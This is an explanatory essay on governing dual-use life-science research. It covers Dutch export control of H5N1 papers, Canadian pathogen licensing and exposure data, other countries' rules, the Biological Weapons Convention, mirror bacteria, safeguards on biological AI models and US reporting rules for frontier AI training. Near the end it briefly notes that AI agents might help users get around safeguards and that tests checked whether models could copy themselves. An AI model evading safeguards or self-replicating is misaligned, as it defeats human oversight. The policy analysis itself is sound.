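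Export licensing was the Dutch government's only legal means of examining Ron Fouchier's paper on ferret-transmissible H5N1 before he sent it to *Science*. If he exported it without a licence, he risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied for one under protest. In the first European review of this kind, officials discussed the paper with foreign scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague, and the responsible minister granted the licence on 27 April 2012. His letter to parliament, Bleker (2012), in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, gives only one reason, that he had taken account of NSABB's favourable advice and the American government's decision to accept it.

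Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. It argued that his methods were already well known and that he was doing basic research into how flu spreads between mammals. The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. It held that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying the particular genetic changes, and that *Science* would not have wanted the paper if it contained nothing new. *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (CIDRAP News, 2013) reports that the judges also considered making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal". They ruled that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

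The ruling on novelty left the public-domain exemption with little value for researchers, since journals rarely publish methods that everyone already knows. The ruling on basic research is more debatable, but Fouchier had weakened his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped write the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, pointed out in a 2015 interview that Fouchier called the work fundamental in some places and a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines in others (The Trench, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*).

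An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in mid-2015 without deciding whether the research was basic. The judges held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one, and so had suffered no damage that a court could put right. The annulment removed the only ruling on whether a scientific paper could be a controlled export, but the licence requirement remained. *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015), a parliamentary question with the health minister's reply, records the government's view that export control was intact and that researchers must check whether they need a licence before they publish. A scientist who wanted a court to settle the point would have to refuse to apply, or apply and be turned down, and nobody is known to have done so since.

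The case also left open whether a paper published inside the EU needs a licence. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in a Dutch journal should not formally need one, although foreign readers would have the article within minutes. Conferences raise the same question, since Fouchier had announced his first results in Malta, which is in the EU. The EU replaced its regulation in 2021, and the new definition of an export includes making technology available electronically to people outside its territory. That seems to cover a Dutch journal with online readers abroad. The European Commission says in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) that publications and conference talks may need a licence, and that neither academic freedom nor a funder's open-access rule exempts researchers. But this guidance isn't binding, and the regulation still exempts basic research and public information.

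Export control has a clear advantage over the American funding rules because it also applies to private research and carries criminal penalties. Its weakness is that it applies late in the research, and Fouchier's altered virus had existed for months by the time he needed a licence. It also depends on a list of pathogens. In 2013 Fouchier was planning experiments on H7N9, a bird flu that had just killed 43 people in China, and he told CIDRAP News that the court's decision would not affect them because H7N9 was not listed. He also predicted that hundreds of papers a year would need permits across the EU, but applications on that scale have not become public.

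American export rules largely exempt published research, but in Europe publishing research may itself count as an export. Two groups could therefore make the same discovery and face different rules about publishing it, as nearly happened with Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka.

Enemark objects that the Dutch government could only allow or forbid full publication, and had too little evidence to be confident in either choice. He proposes that the government instead license the export of a paper to a list of named scientists, then send the findings to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention. Sending the findings to all members would address the suspicion that a country was hiding weapons research. But it would also give the details to nearly 190 governments, so the details would probably not stay restricted for long.

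The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences made a more practical proposal for a standing committee that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards, whenever a project took an unexpected turn. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. That may be true, but the committee could have learned about a project years before an export office, which normally hears about it when something is ready to leave the country.

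### Who needs a licence in Canada

Canada passed its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009, and the full licensing system began in December 2015. The Act sorts pathogens into four risk groups. Anyone who handles a pathogen from group 2 or above, including universities, hospitals, companies and amateur biologists, needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. Group 2 includes common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, so the Canadian system covers far more pathogens than the American register of select agents. The Act exempts pathogens in their natural environment, such as those in an uncultured patient sample. The virologist in the earlier sections would fall under separate animal health rules if her livestock virus could not infect people.

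In Canada, the operator of a laboratory like the one in Reedley would have broken the law by keeping cultures of HIV or tuberculosis without a licence. Officials would not have had to show that he was doing anything dangerous, though they would still have had to find him. A project that moves from a university to a company remains within the Canadian system.

The agency's inspectors can enter a licensed laboratory, examine its records and take samples. Each licence holder must have a biological safety officer, and people with access to the agents most suited to weapons need a security clearance. An applicant that intends to do research must also submit a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks, including how it will recognize work with dual-use potential. The agency publishes guidance on this, but the institution decides which work has that potential. A licence covers a laboratory's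 activities in general, so federal officials don't approve each experiment.

An experiment at the University of Alberta showed how heavily oversight depends on local judgement. In 2017 it became known that virologists there had rebuilt horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, with money from an American drug company. Horsepox is not known to harm people, but it is closely related to smallpox. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* argues that the published method was not a recipe for smallpox, though it offered some general guidance to people who already had the skills. Canadian law covered the laboratory despite its private funding, but a World Health Organization (WHO) committee noted that the authorities who dealt with the project may not have fully appreciated its significance.

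### What the Canadian incident figures show

Licence holders must report incidents to the agency without delay, and the agency publishes an analysis every year. In 2024 it received 185 reports and confirmed 71 exposures involving 132 people (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). There was one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. Half of the reports arrived within five days of the incident. Human error or cutting corners played a part in 62 percent of the confirmed exposures, which is consistent with Gryphon Scientific's conclusion about American laboratories, based on much sparser data.

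The number of exposures has been rising. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 confirmed exposures, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63. In 2024 there were 71 exposures and 1,052 active licences, or 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 for 2016 to 2023. The difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant increase would not show whether laboratories had become less careful or were reporting exposures more honestly.

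Over the longer run, few exposures have led to illness. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,058 people were affected between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 36 had a suspected or confirmed infection, or blood tests showing an immune response to the microbe. More than half of the 1,058 worked in hospitals, where technicians often culture a patient's sample before they know what is in it.

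The data therefore describe the hazards of diagnostic work much better than those of dual-use research. They do not show how many licensed projects could make a pathogen more dangerous, or how often an institution changed such a project. Between 2016 and 2023, private companies averaged 11.5 exposures per 1,000 licences and academic laboratories averaged 106.9, but these rates are hard to compare. Companies may be safer, handle pathogens less often or report fewer of their exposures, and one licence can cover a single room or a large campus. Still, the United States has no national record that would allow even this rough comparison.

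### The dismissals in Winnipeg

The National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg is one of the few places in Canada that can handle the most dangerous viruses, including Ebola. It belongs to the Public Health Agency, which also enforces the Act. In March 2019 the laboratory sent samples of Ebola and Nipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That July, officials escorted two of the Winnipeg laboratory's scientists, Xiangguo Qiu and her husband Keding Cheng, from the building, and in January 2021 the agency dismissed them.

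The government resisted opposition demands for the records for almost three years. The papers it released in February 2024 show that Canada's intelligence service believed Qiu had concealed close ties to Chinese institutions and had passed scientific knowledge and materials to China. She denied wrongdoing when investigators questioned her. The Public Health Agency of Canada has said that the shipment to Wuhan was unrelated to the scientists' removal. No criminal charges against either scientist have become public.

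The licensing system checks whether a laboratory can contain a pathogen and whether its staff have clearances, and both scientists had passed their checks. It was not designed to detect the risk in this case, which came from outside relationships that the agency knew about only if staff disclosed them. The agency's concern reportedly began with a Chinese patent that named Qiu as an inventor, not with a biosafety inspection. The regulator also had a conflict of interest, since it was investigating its own laboratory and its minister had to answer for both.

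Governments now treat such cases as research security, which aims to keep foreign states from exploiting universities and laboratories. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) examined the risks and opportunities of linking these policies to export controls in Europe. The two overlap when a scientist sends a virus or a method abroad. But a project can be dangerous without any foreign influence, so research security is a poor substitute for reviewing the experiment itself.

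### Germany's committees and the law it did not pass

The German government responded to the H5N1 dispute by asking its Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, whether the country needed new rules. In 2014 the council recommended a law that would define dual use research of concern and require scientists to consult a national commission before starting it. German laws already required permits for work with pathogens and for genetic engineering, but they dealt mainly with accidents.

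The main research organizations preferred to govern themselves. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, issued recommendations the same year and set up a joint committee to promote them. The two organizations asked universities and institutes to create local ethics committees for security-relevant research, and more than 100 institutions have since created one or named a person to fill that role. Unlike the American policies, the scheme covers every discipline, so a committee may review work on both pathogens and surveillance software.

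A local committee can advise a scientist to change or abandon a project, but it cannot legally forbid one. The joint committee supports the local ones and does not license research. Supporters of this arrangement argue that a legal definition would be too vague or soon out of date, and that scientists are more willing to bring doubts to colleagues than to a regulator. Germany's constitution also gives research unusually strong protection. These are good reasons to draft a law carefully, but they don't address the problem of a company that has no committee or a scientist who never asks for advice. More than twelve years after the Ethics Council's report, there is no public sign that parliament is about to adopt its proposal.

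### Britain and China

Britain has no law specifically on dual-use research either, but its rules for preventing accidents would bring much of the riskiest work to the government's attention. Laboratories at companies as well as universities need the consent of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before they begin genetic modification work in the two highest risk classes. Under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, sites that hold listed pathogens must also notify the Home Office, and police advisers check their security.

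Neither system covers the risk that a published result could help an attacker, which is left mostly to funders. Wellcome, a large medical research foundation, and two of the public research councils have asked applicants since 2005 to consider whether their work could be misused. In a 2023 strategy, the government promised to strengthen biological security across the country, but by late 2026 this had not led to a law on dual-use research. A British company making an altered flu virus would therefore have to convince a regulator that it could contain the virus. Unless export control applied, it could then publish the method without any official considering the danger of misuse.

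China has the broadest law of the three. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology, genetic data and biological weapons. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organizations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must get approval or register the work with the authorities. Older rules already required approval for experiments with the most dangerous pathogens.

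Later rules added an ethics review. Since December 2023, outside experts have had to re-examine certain kinds of research after an institution's own committee approves it. These include the synthesis of new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment. Separate rules, in force since May 2026, govern clinical research on new biomedical techniques, so they have little bearing on work with pathogens.

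Under the written rules, a Chinese project may face more compulsory checks than a privately funded American one. What happens in practice is much harder to tell, because China publishes nothing like Canada's annual incident analysis and outsiders can't see how officials classify projects. The dispute over the Wuhan laboratory's records shows that this secrecy harms China as well as everyone else.

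### The WHO framework and how many countries have rules

In September 2022 WHO published a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It treats biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research together, and sets out what governments, funders, institutions, publishers and individual scientists could each do. A country with no rules can use it as a checklist. WHO cannot require anyone to adopt it, and there is no public tally of how many governments have. In May 2024 WHO's member states passed a non-binding resolution urging one another to improve the management of laboratory risks. The United States, which has the longest record of dual-use policies, left WHO in January 2026.

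Two projects have tried to count the countries that oversee dual-use research. The Global Health Security Index, compiled by American health security groups and the research arm of *The Economist*'s publisher, covered 195 countries in 2021. It found that 94 percent had no national oversight of such research, which leaves about a dozen that had some. The test was generous, because a country could get credit for a law, a responsible agency or even evidence of a national assessment.

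Global BioLabs, a project based at King's College London and George Mason University, focused on countries with laboratories at the highest containment level. In 2021 it found national policies on dual-use research in only three of 23 countries: Australia, Canada and the United States. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had weaker arrangements, such as conditions set by funders. In its 2023 report, the project counted 27 countries that had such laboratories or were planning them.

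Both counts are several years old, and the American policy behind one of the three entries has since changed twice. They also record only whether rules exist, not whether anyone follows them. But such errors could not explain so wide a gap. A scientist who wanted to avoid review could choose from well over 100 countries, though far fewer have the facilities and trained staff for the most dangerous work.

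### Why the Biological Weapons Convention does not fill the gap

The nearly 190 members of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, promise never to develop or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether research is allowed depends on its purpose, so a country may make even a dangerous virus more transmissible to study pandemics, as long as the purpose really is peaceful. Members must also share technology for peaceful uses as fully as possible without helping anyone acquire biological weapons, and these two duties conflict whenever a useful method could also be misused.

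The Biological Weapons Convention has no body that checks whether members comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organization in The Hague with several hundred staff, including inspectors. The biological convention has only a support unit of a few people in Geneva, who organize meetings and collect the forms in which governments declare their high-containment laboratories and defence research. Only a little over half of the members usually submit these forms, and the unit has no power to verify them. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001, when the United States withdrew its support.

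In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which Washington and Kyiv denied. The convention's members held a special meeting but reached no conclusion, and the Security Council then voted down Russia's request for an investigation. Most governments found the accusation baseless, but the convention provided no neutral inspector who could visit the laboratories to check it.

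Later that year the members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not agree on a package in time. Because the group works by consensus, one government can block a proposal that nearly all others support. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, with an AI system to verify compliance. By early December 2026 no agreement on a verification body had been widely reported, nor any detailed plan for the American system. The group can continue until the next review conference, due no later than 2027.

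Even a successful agreement would target weapons programmes. Inspectors who visited Rotterdam in 2011 would have found a well-run influenza laboratory with a public health purpose and would have had no reason to object under the convention.

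## Mirror life and biological AI models: two lines of research that the rules had not foreseen

Nearly all the rules described so far apply to known pathogens or altered versions of them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made and which several of them had once hoped to make. They thought such bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Over the next year or so, research groups released more than a thousand AI models for biology, very few of which had any documented safeguard against misuse. The American policy of July 2026 deals with both subjects briefly. A footnote bars federal money for creating mirror bacteria, and another passage leaves research done entirely on computers almost untouched.

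### What a mirror organism would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. How molecules interact depends on their shape, so a reversed molecule often does not fit where the normal one would. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but their bodies cannot use it, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out.

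Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system often ignores them. These molecules cannot reproduce, but a mirror bacterium could, since it would be a complete living cell whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory. According to BBC Science Focus, the worry comes from progress in two separate fields. Some researchers are making mirror molecules, while others are trying to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts. Somebody who could do both might be able to build a mirror cell.

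Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the qualities that make mirror molecules attractive as drugs would make a mirror cell dangerous. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally kills them. But it depends heavily on recognizing molecular shapes, and in experiments mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. If the body failed to respond, mirror bacteria might multiply until they killed their host, without needing any special adaptation to it.

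Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through soil and water like an invasive species and repeatedly infect people, crops and wildlife. Adamala and colleagues did not predict this outcome but said they could not rule it out.

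They also doubted that containment would work for long. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a substance not found in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard. Another laboratory could remove it on purpose, which would be much easier than building the first mirror cell.

### Who noticed the danger

No government office or advisory board is known to have raised the alarm about mirror life. RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risks for the US government, published a few weeks before the warning in *Science*, did not include mirror life among its six hazards. A few scientists had written about the danger earlier, but nobody had examined it thoroughly.

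In 2019 biologists at a workshop recommended that the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, pay for early work towards mirror cells, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article in MIT Technology Review. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, attended and hoped the project would show how to design cells, or even how life began. He later signed the warning. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell herself, also signed it (The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*).

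The 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and people who wanted to build the cells, and most were sceptical when they began. They published a 299-page technical report with the article. As in 1974, some of those who gave the warning gave up work of their own. They also believed they had more time than Paul Berg's group had, because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, said it was "probably quite some ways off", and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates from 10 to 50 years.

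This is a good result, but it depended on scientists choosing to investigate a project that some of them wanted to pursue. A funder reviewing one proposal for a mirror enzyme would have had little reason to ask what the whole field was working towards.

### Where to draw the line

Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers discussed mirror life in Paris in June 2025, and The Debrief reported a consensus that self-regulation would not be enough. Meetings in Manchester and Washington followed that September. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

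Few people now defend making a mirror bacterium. The main disagreement is over which of the steps towards one a ban should cover. Adamala and colleagues would ban making any mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, as well as a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They want governments to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. But they recommend no new limits on individual mirror molecules, and think most research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

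The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, so a mirror version could give drug developers a better way to make mirror proteins. It could also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, suggested at the Washington workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Other participants thought major technical hurdles might remain even after somebody had made one. The workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

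Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke there, warned against a pause with no stated conditions for ending it, which she considers a ban in disguise. She also recalled that some early bans on human cloning defined it so badly that they covered ordinary laboratory work. By then, UNESCO's bioethics committee had drafted a call for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, but Charo noted that nobody could enforce it.

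### The sceptics

Some scientists think the danger is overstated, or at least unproven. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so the warnings rest on experiments with molecules and on general biology. Participants in the Washington workshop disagreed about how the immune system would respond and whether mirror cells could survive in the wild. According to the Russian-language news site KZ24, British government advisers have noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

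Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in a September 2025 *Nature* commentary (listed in *Mirror Life*, 2025) that fears about mirror organisms should be weighed against what mirror molecules could do for science and medicine. Charo gave a reason to be wary of early alarm, which was that the annual US threat assessment listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in later editions.

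These arguments are much stronger against restricting mirror molecules than against banning mirror cells. Banning the cells would sacrifice few benefits, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways, and the cells could do enormous and probably irreversible harm. Banning mirror ribosomes would sacrifice more, and how much safety it would add depends on how hard the remaining steps to a mirror cell are, which nobody knows. Researchers could settle part of the dispute without building anything dangerous by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and both sides have reason to want that work done.

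Several workshop participants wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments can rely on adjusting the rules as they go. They argue that there are few reliable early warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to work openly with China on shared limits. This policy would be hard to sustain politically, but a secret American programme would give other governments a reason to start their own.

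Better detection would help after a release but would do little to prevent one. In November, Nield (2026) reported a possible detection method in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

### What the American footnote covers

The July 2026 policy was the first American research policy in this series to mention mirror organisms. Its seven banned outcomes mostly describe changes to an existing microbe, such as making it more transmissible. A mirror bacterium built from non-living parts would not obviously fit any of them, so an applicant could have argued that the ban did not apply. The U.S. Government closed that gap with a footnote specifying that the first outcome, making an agent more harmful, "includes creation of mirror organisms".

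The footnote does not mention mirror genomes, mirror ribosomes or any other step toward a mirror cell. The ban does cover research that "seeks" a listed outcome, so a laboratory that said it was making a mirror ribosome to build a mirror cell should not get federal money. A laboratory that made the same ribosome to produce drugs probably could. Reviewers would have to rely on the stated purpose unless the agencies' guidance names particular precursors.

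The policy would not stop a company or a foreign laboratory from trying to make a mirror organism with private money. Several philanthropic funders have said they will not pay for such work, according to *Mirror-image life*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, but their refusal does not bind other funders.

### AI models that propose proteins and genomes

A biological AI model learns patterns from large collections of DNA, protein or other biological data, much as a chatbot learns from text. Some models predict how a protein will fold or whether a mutation will help a virus resist a drug. Others generate designs for new proteins or even whole genomes. Researchers use these models to look for medicines and design vaccines, but the same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous virus or toxin.

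Most rules on pathogens apply when somebody handles a microbe, so they don't cover a biological AI model on a university server. For much the same reason, the 2012 dual-use policy would probably have missed the mathematical study of an attack on the milk supply.

Rules designed for large AI models also fit biological models poorly. Peppin et al. (2025) note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models. That threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives a range of about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations for biological models with reported figures, so the order would have reached only the largest of them. Epoch AI also thinks progress in this field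 depends more on good data than on computing power, so a small model trained on the right data could be more worrying than a big one.

### The exemption for work on computers

The July 2026 policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including software development and the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. If a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply.

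Suppose the virologist from the earlier sections asks an AI model which mutations would help her livestock virus spread. The policy does not bar her from using federal money for this, even if the model gives a useful and dangerous answer. Once she asks for federal money to make the altered virus, she must declare the project, and it may be banned. If her collaborator works at a listed foreign institute, the exemption no longer covers even the computer work.

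There are sensible reasons for the exemption. Biologists run so many harmless calculations that reviewing them would overwhelm any committee, and a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. But a design can spread as information, and the policy itself counts harmful information as a possible serious consequence of research. Review at the next step works for a scientist who applies for a grant, as the virologist did. A person who meant harm would not apply, so the first outsider able to notice might be a company that receives an order for synthetic DNA.

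The White House science office is supposed to convene an interagency group to follow developments where biology and AI meet, including computational research. The policy's wording gives the group only a monitoring role, though Nextgov described it as an oversight body. The policy sets no deadline for the group, does not name its members and does not require it to publish anything. It is unclear whether the group had met by early December 2026.

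### How many models have safeguards

Three surveys give an idea of what such a group would find. Epoch AI produced two of them, with funding from Sentinel Bio. The first, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), reported on more than 360 models. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, carried out the third, and *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) explains its method.

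| | First Epoch AI survey | RAND Europe and Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Second Epoch AI survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or tools | More than 360 | 1,131 found, 57 assessed | 1,196 |
| Selection | Mainly recent models that were advanced, large or influential | Literature searches and expert suggestions, cut to a varied set of the most advanced tools | Models released since September 2024, from about 34,000 search results |
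| What it measured | Whether a model had any safeguard | Capabilities open to misuse, maturity and availability | Safeguards, risk assessments and openness |
| Main result | Fewer than 3 percent had one | 13 tools of high concern and 15 that needed a closer look | 3.2 percent had one |

The 3.2 percent in the second Epoch AI survey includes general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.2, nearly all of which have safeguards. Among the other models, 1.4 percent, or roughly 17, had safeguards. Only 2.5 percent of all the models had a documented pre-release risk assessment.

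Many of the models behind these percentages probably need no safeguard. A program that predicts whether a molecule will bind to a human protein, for example, is a long way from a weapon. Epoch AI relied on what developers had published, so it could have missed safeguards that nobody described, and it had little information about drug companies' private models. An AI system extracted most of the data, though people checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards worked.

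The index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is more useful for deciding what to worry about, because its researchers looked at what each tool could do. Of the 57 tools they assessed, 13 were of high concern, and more than 60 percent of those 13 were open source. Several could do things like predict which mutations would help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The researchers chose the 57 from among the most advanced tools, so the high-concern share of nearly a quarter is a poor guide to biological AI in general.

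RAND also notes that no dedicated global observatory follows these tools. It is building one that will publish summaries and give governments more detailed assessments. This would provide better monitoring than anything in the July policy, but a research institute cannot make a developer change or withdraw a model.

### What the tools can and cannot do

The National Academies' March 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, concluded that existing tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins but not a new virus from scratch. The data needed to train a model to do that did not exist, and anyone with a design would still have to make and test it in a laboratory.

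Part of that judgement, that AI models "cannot design a working virus", needed qualifying within months. In September 2025 researchers in California reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. These viruses are among the simplest known, the researchers used a natural one as a template, and none of the designs can infect people. Viruses that cause human disease are generally more complicated, and there is much less data on what makes them spread.

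General-purpose AI could also make the specialist tools easier to use. Many of these tools have been safe in practice mainly because few people knew how to run them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, cites recent tests in which AI agents chose and operated several biological tools. The forum warned that agents might also help users get around safeguards.

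Laboratory skill remains a barrier. The best evidence comes from a 2025 trial in which AI did not make novices more successful at laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND studied transcripts from the trial and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This evidence is getting old, though, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The same digest quotes a claim that AI "can already design novel biological threats", but the work on bacterial viruses does not support a claim that strong.

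### Managed access and the case for openness

One response is to restrict who can use the riskiest tools. NTI's framework for managed access, summarized in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, combines grading tools by risk, giving different users different levels of access, and checking that users are legitimate. A developer could leave a harmless protein model open to everyone but require proof of affiliation to use a model trained on human viruses. In an August report described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND also recommended protecting biological tools and datasets.

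Managed access works only while the developer controls the model, because nobody can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. The developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on genomes, left certain viral sequences out of its training data to make it less useful for designing pathogens. Epoch AI warns that when a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, someone with the missing data can train it further and restore the lost ability.

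The case for openness is strong for most of the field. Universities produce the large majority of published biological models, and few could afford staff to check every user. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database builds on an earlier one, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Closing such models would slow much medical research, and scientists in poorer countries might have the most trouble proving that they qualify for access. Open models also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Peppin et al. add that much of the research on AI and biological risk was speculative or methodologically weak, which is a reason not to use it to justify restricting the whole field.

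This argument does not require every model to be open. It is weakest for the few tools that can predict how a human pathogen might spread better or escape a vaccine, because they have fewer legitimate users and the possible harm is far greater. These tools are hard to identify before release because so few developers assess the risk at all. The essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that even basic measurements of what these models can do are still missing.

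Restricting some data may be more practical than restricting models, because the field is short of data. Scientists already accept some limits on data access. Users of GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, must register and agree to its terms, and Epoch AI still found 38 models trained on its data. But those terms are mainly meant to protect the rights of people who share sequences. To prevent misuse, a database's operators would also have to check what users planned to build and decide what to do about the copies researchers already have.

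## What governments can see of frontier AI development

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models and keep much of their research secret, whereas universities publish most of the biological models described in the last section. For about a year, American companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required this. Officials now rely on a European law, a few state laws, voluntary agreements and whatever private researchers can work out from public evidence.

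### Why the control points of biology fit AI poorly

The virologist in the earlier sections had to satisfy a funding agency, a university committee and perhaps a DNA supplier, but a company training a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) deals with none of them. Its money comes from investors and customers, so no federal agency reviews its proposals or can stop the work by withholding funds. No federal rule requires it to have anything like a biosafety committee. The nearest equivalent to listed pathogens is the advanced chips used for training, but American controls on these mainly restrict exports. Journal editors see little of the work, because companies have commercial reasons not to publish their methods.

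That leaves a model's release, which can come months after training ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Before release, a company's staff can use a new model to write software or help develop its successor, and thieves can try to steal it. Several of the 2026 AI agent incidents covered in the next section happened during companies' own tests.

Governments can find frontier AI developers more easily than they can find biology labs. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre and a great deal of electricity, so few companies can do it, and none could do it unnoticed in a warehouse like the one in Reedley. Officials know who the main developers are, but not necessarily what they are training or what their tests have found.

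### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), was the American government's first attempt to make training visible. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a total known as training compute. Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
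- who held the model's weights and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done about them

Until the government wrote testing standards, the results had to cover any tests of whether the model could help someone obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity.

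The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information about industries important to national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify the department every quarter of any training run above the threshold, including runs planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop.

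The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The law the department relied on required it to justify the rule as a way to keep the defence industry supplied with safe, reliable AI. This was a somewhat awkward basis for monitoring catastrophic risk, though the department also argued that it needed to know about capabilities an enemy could use. The same law makes the answers confidential, so the public never learned what the survey found.

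President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the Commerce rule as unfinished in a copy from November 2024, and there is no public sign that the department completed it. The revocation ended the only federal duty to report plans to train a frontier model. A later president could make a similar demand under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps that law in force.

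### How to estimate training compute

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

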